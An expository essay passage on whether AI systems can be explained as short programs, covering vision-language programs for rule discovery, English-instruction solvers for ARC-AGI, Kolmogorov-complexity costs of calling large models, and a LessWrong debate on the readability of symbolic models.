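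Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, use this idea to discover rules from labelled pictures. Their system receives pictures that follow an unknown rule and pictures that don't, 12 or 20 in total. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, suggests objects, properties and actions that might matter, then lists which of them appear in each picture. A ten-second search combines simple tests on these lists, such as "contains a candle", using "and", "or", "not" and comparisons of counts. The system keeps the program that gets the most examples right. If several tie, it prefers programs whose terms score highly on

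(n₊/N₊) × n₊/(n₊ + n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples in which the term appears, and N₊ is the total number of positive examples.

For one set of pictures, the result was "contains a birthday cake and contains candles". The vision-language model alone had produced "contains candles", which also fitted one of the pictures that should have been excluded.

The table shows how well models judged new pictures, both directly and when used inside programs. The scores are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 50%. COCOLogic uses photographs, and CLEVR-Hans3 uses computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes.

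| Model | Average of five datasets | COCOLogic | CLEVR-Hans3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 57.4% → 70.9% | 71.5% → 81.0% | 48.3% → 74.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 61.5% → 68.3% | 78.4% → 76.7% | 48.3% → 73.3% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 58.5% → 65.5% | 77.9% → 70.1% | 50.0% → 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.1% → 69.5% | 73.2% → 80.5% | 46.1% → 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.4% → 68.9% | 73.9% → 79.1% | 50.0% → 66.1% |

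Programs did better in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and dataset. In a separate test, Wüst and colleagues gave language models the same lists of objects and found that the gain came mostly from searching for a rule, not from the lists. So the logical part of these tasks has a short program, and finding it explicitly works better than relying on the network.

The programs shorten the rule that combines "candle" and "cake", but they leave out seeing, which is the part that von Neumann thought might fill thousands of volumes. A short program can also fit the examples and still be wrong. For pictures of people carrying surfboards, one program found from 20 examples tested only whether someone was holding something, which was correct for 96% of the pictures. With 100 examples, the search found a program that also included walking and the surfboard.

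### English as a programming language

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles, each of which shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2024 Jeremy Berman built a system in which a language model wrote many Python functions for each puzzle, then improved the ones that worked best on the examples. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported that the system scored 53.6%, compared with 14% for the language model alone.

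A year later, Berman replaced the Python with English, as he explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025). Grok-4, a language model from xAI, writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. The system scores each set by having other copies of the model follow it on the example grids. If none is perfect, the system revises each of the best five separately, then combines the best ones to write five more. It scored 79.6% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 29.4% on the harder second version, where the previous best was 25%.

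Berman switched because the rules in the second version were often too complicated to write neatly in Python. They depend on context, and the code would have been unwieldy and easy to break. *New top score on ARC-AGI-2-pub (29.4%)* (2025) quotes him as saying that, in English, every puzzle fits in ten bullet points and most fit in five. Ten bullet points of 100 characters each fill half a page.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from English, because the language model changed too. Trelis says in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that English programs were not possible with models weaker than Grok 4. A first-person account of the same switch, published in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, also credits stronger models, which could reason about the descriptions and check them. Python remained useful. ARC Prize describes a rival system by E. Pang that kept Python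 and built up a library of reusable routines, and Imbue (2026) later used evolving Python programs on the second version. By then the best model had reached 84.6% on that version, so the 2025 scores were out of date.

English instructions are short because words such as "object", "inside" and "symmetrical" replace long pieces of code. But they are inexact, so they don't fully meet the definition of a program used here. A language model may interpret the same sentence differently each time, unlike a Python function, which gives the same answer when run twice on one grid. The model may also badly misread the sentence. Berman describes models that "think" for 20 minutes, call an object symmetrical when it obviously isn't, and can't recognize the error when corrected. A person can therefore understand the instruction "if the object is symmetrical" without knowing what the model will do with it.

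### What it costs to call a model

A ten-line program takes about 3,200 bits. A model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes 128 billion bits, or 8 million pages. If the program calls the model, the model is 40 million times as long as the part that people read. Some of the Python programs for attention heads have the same problem on a smaller scale, because they call spaCy and its trained components.

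Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x | y), makes the claim exact. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can use y for free. Apart from a small overhead,

K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x | y).

If y is a vision-language model and x is a table of answers to "is there a birthday cake with candles?", then K(x | y) may be tiny. That doesn't show that K(x) is small, because the bound on K(x) also includes K(y), which could be enormous. Even if K(y) is enormous, K(x) could still be small, since a much smaller network might be enough for this one question.

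Sharing can justify a large primitive. Suppose that it takes S bits, that each of T tasks needs a program of p bits to use it, and that the alternative is a separate network of m bits for each task. The shared primitive takes less space if

S + Tp < Tm, or T > S/(m − p).

With S at 128 billion bits and separate networks the size of ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, sharing saves space after 320 tasks. If each separate network could be as small as the ImageNet classifier that Zhou and colleagues compressed to 450 kilobytes, sharing would save space only after about 36,000 tasks. People use vision-language models for many different tasks, so the model may well be worth its length. But it would still fill 8 million pages, which is too long to read no matter how many tasks share it.

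A tested specification is a better reason to leave a primitive's code out of the program's length. Programmers call a sorting routine without reading its code because they know it should return the same items in order, and anyone can check that it does. The function that lists the objects in a picture has no such guarantee. Wüst and colleagues found that models sometimes left out properties they had apparently recognised, and that about 13% of one model's lists for COCOLogic were malformed.

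Their system at least lets people find and fix some of these faults. InternVL3's output rarely included the size of objects in CLEVR-Hans3, although the rules depended on size. When the researchers added functions that query the model directly about an object's size relative to the others, accuracy rose to 96%. With Qwen3, some programs relied on the colours red and gold, which happened to distinguish the examples but weren't part of the rule. Removing those two words from the vocabulary raised accuracy by 13.3%. The researchers had to understand the task to make these changes, but they didn't have to alter the network's weights.

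The last reason is that people may already have the concept. A reader can predict what "contains a candle" should return for nearly any picture without a theory of how people recognise candles. People explain their own judgements in the same way. Someone who says "it's a birthday party, because there are candles on the cake" has given a useful explanation without describing how their own vision works. The risk is that the network's concept of a candle doesn't quite match the reader's. The labels in sparse autoencoder dictionaries have the same problem.

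Whether to count a primitive's own length as part of the program therefore depends on the question. "No candles" may be enough to tell someone why a system rejected a picture. But if the question is whether vision is a short algorithm, leaving the candle detector out of the count assumes most of the answer.

### Would a large symbolic model be readable?

A long-running exchange on the forum LessWrong concerns how much of a program's readability comes from its names. John Wentworth started it in 2022 with *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a diagram of causes in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. The words in the diagram make it look easy to understand, but replacing them with random strings would leave the mathematical model unchanged. Wentworth argues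 that interpreting a model means working out what its parts correspond to in the world, so a variable called "tree" needs checking just as much as a neuron that seems to detect trees, and the name may stop people from noticing this.

One commenter thinks the title goes too far. A symbolic model with five unlabelled numbers is plainly easier to read than a network with 5,000. But the commenter expects any symbolic model that covers the whole world to need something like a trillion numbers where a network needs a quadrillion, and at that size the difference hardly matters because nobody could read either.

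A commenter who works on probabilistic programming, which includes models like the one for handwritten characters, was more hopeful. The commenter distinguished readable structure from readable names and suggested that language models could supply the names. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had proposed that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. The commenter offered three counterexamples: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for producing images, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. Each is too complex for one person to understand completely, but people designed them, and they are useful and far more readable than a network.

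The first commenter agreed that Gwern's rule was exaggerated, but doubted that the examples extend far enough. A model of the world would need to include the usual colour of tyres, the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day, and when to try a particular inequality in a proof. Such a model might be a billion times as complicated as the one for characters. Wentworth added that large programs written by people have the same weakness, since many ordinary bugs occur when a variable no longer contains what its name suggests.

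Unity and RenderMan show that a program too long for one reader can be readable in parts. They are weaker evidence about vision because they produce an image from a scene that artists supply. Their programmers also decided what each part would mean before writing it, whereas an automatic search has to discover useful parts, which may not match any human concept. The probabilistic programmer conceded that program synthesis was still at an early stage in discovering such parts, and that readable models might perform worse on low-level visual patterns.

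Wentworth's random strings are less of a problem in short programs. MIPS's program for binary addition uses "b" for the carry, and a reader can still work out what "b" means from how the program uses it. Another commenter argues similarly that, in larger systems, someone who recognises a Fourier transform can replace it with a call to a standard library without knowing what the signal represents. But reading the code would not reveal that a variable stands for candles if the only evidence is in a trained network's response to pictures.

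### Signs that a primitive has earned its place

By DreamCoder's criterion, any proposed primitive is useful if it reduces the total length over a set of tasks, with the primitive's own full length counted once. Researchers should choose the tasks beforehand and hold some out, since a primitive made for particular examples can shorten the programs for only those examples. Ellis and colleagues found that, on tasks not used in training, DreamCoder solved more than versions of the system that simply saved whole solutions as new routines.

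The primitive's error rate also needs to be measured separately, on inputs unlike the ones its designers used. Even a low error rate matters when a program combines many calls. If a program needs ten calls to be right and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the program succeeds about 90% of the time. At 95% per call, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

Another test is to replace the primitive with a different implementation of the same specification. A program that calls one sorting routine works just as well with another. If the program about candles and cake fails when a different vision-language model supplies the lists, it depended on something that isn't written in it. Wüst and colleagues tested five models, but their results don't show whether programs transfer between models, because the system searched for new programs for each one. Running each model's programs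 with the other four would test this and take little compute.

People who have read only the primitive's description should be able to predict its output on new inputs, including awkward ones such as an unlit candle or a drawing of one. If the program is meant to explain an existing network, researchers also have to find the primitive inside that network, using a simple mapping, and put it through a replacement test. A candle detector could pass all the other tests and still be absent from the classifier being explained.
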